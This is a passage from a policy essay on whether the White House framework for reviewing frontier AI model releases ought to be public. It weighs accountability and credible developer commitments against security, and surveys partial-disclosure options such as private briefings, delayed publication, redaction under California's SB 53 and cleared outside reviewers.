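### Reasons for openness

Accountability matters most when officials could favour some companies over others. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a history of punishing AI companies that resist it. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes favouritism a reasonable concern, though it doesn't prove that anyone has misused the White House AI framework. Published criteria would also protect officials, who could cite them when a rejected company complained. Gold (2026)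 reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked for the framework's release.

Openness can also make promises more credible. Suppose three developers would each accept a 30-day delay for review if the other two did the same. None has to fear losing a month to a rival if they can all see that the others are taking part. When participation is secret, each may suspect the others of skipping the review and skip it too. The government has not published a list of participants, so a developer may not be sure which competitors are submitting models.

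Research on public pledges gives some support to this argument. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), by Michael Tomz, reports an experiment in which Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who had never made it. The public can't disapprove of a leader for breaking a promise it never knew about. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, examines more than 20,000 pledges in 12 countries and finds that parties governing alone were the most likely to keep theirs.

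Publishing a pledge does not guarantee that a government will keep it. Labour did not keep its pledge to regulate frontier developers, even though it governed without a coalition partner. Few voters cared enough about AI to punish the party for this. But because the pledge was public, members of the Lords could ask ministers what had happened to it.

Outsiders can also measure how well companies keep public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the promises they made under Biden, using only what the companies disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points. A low score could mean that a company broke a promise or kept it without telling anyone, which is a reason for companies to publish more.

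### Partial disclosure

A government can brief a few legislators in private. This protects secrets and lets someone outside the executive branch ask questions, but legislators who find a problem can't describe it to voters or check it with most outside experts. Briefings work better if the committee receiving them has its own technical staff with security clearances.

Governments could also delay publication, which the central bank's transcripts show can work. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, since companies replace frontier models within months. Officials could instead publish a test result once the developer has fixed the weakness or released a successor. The information would then be less useful to an attacker but still recent enough for researchers to learn from.

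California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Britain similarly publishes a National Risk Register based on a classified assessment of its own risks.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks that would keep the benchmark secret. Research centres that already have security clearances would assess the government's tests, and a civilian agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they are more independent than auditors paid by developers. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be reluctant to criticise it. Trahan prefers to put oversight in a civilian agency, as the FRONTIER Act would,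 so that the public can see and question it.

Redacting the seven-page framework looks like the easiest of these options, since officials could remove any classified thresholds and publish the rest. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. A judge can check that claim by reading the documents in private.
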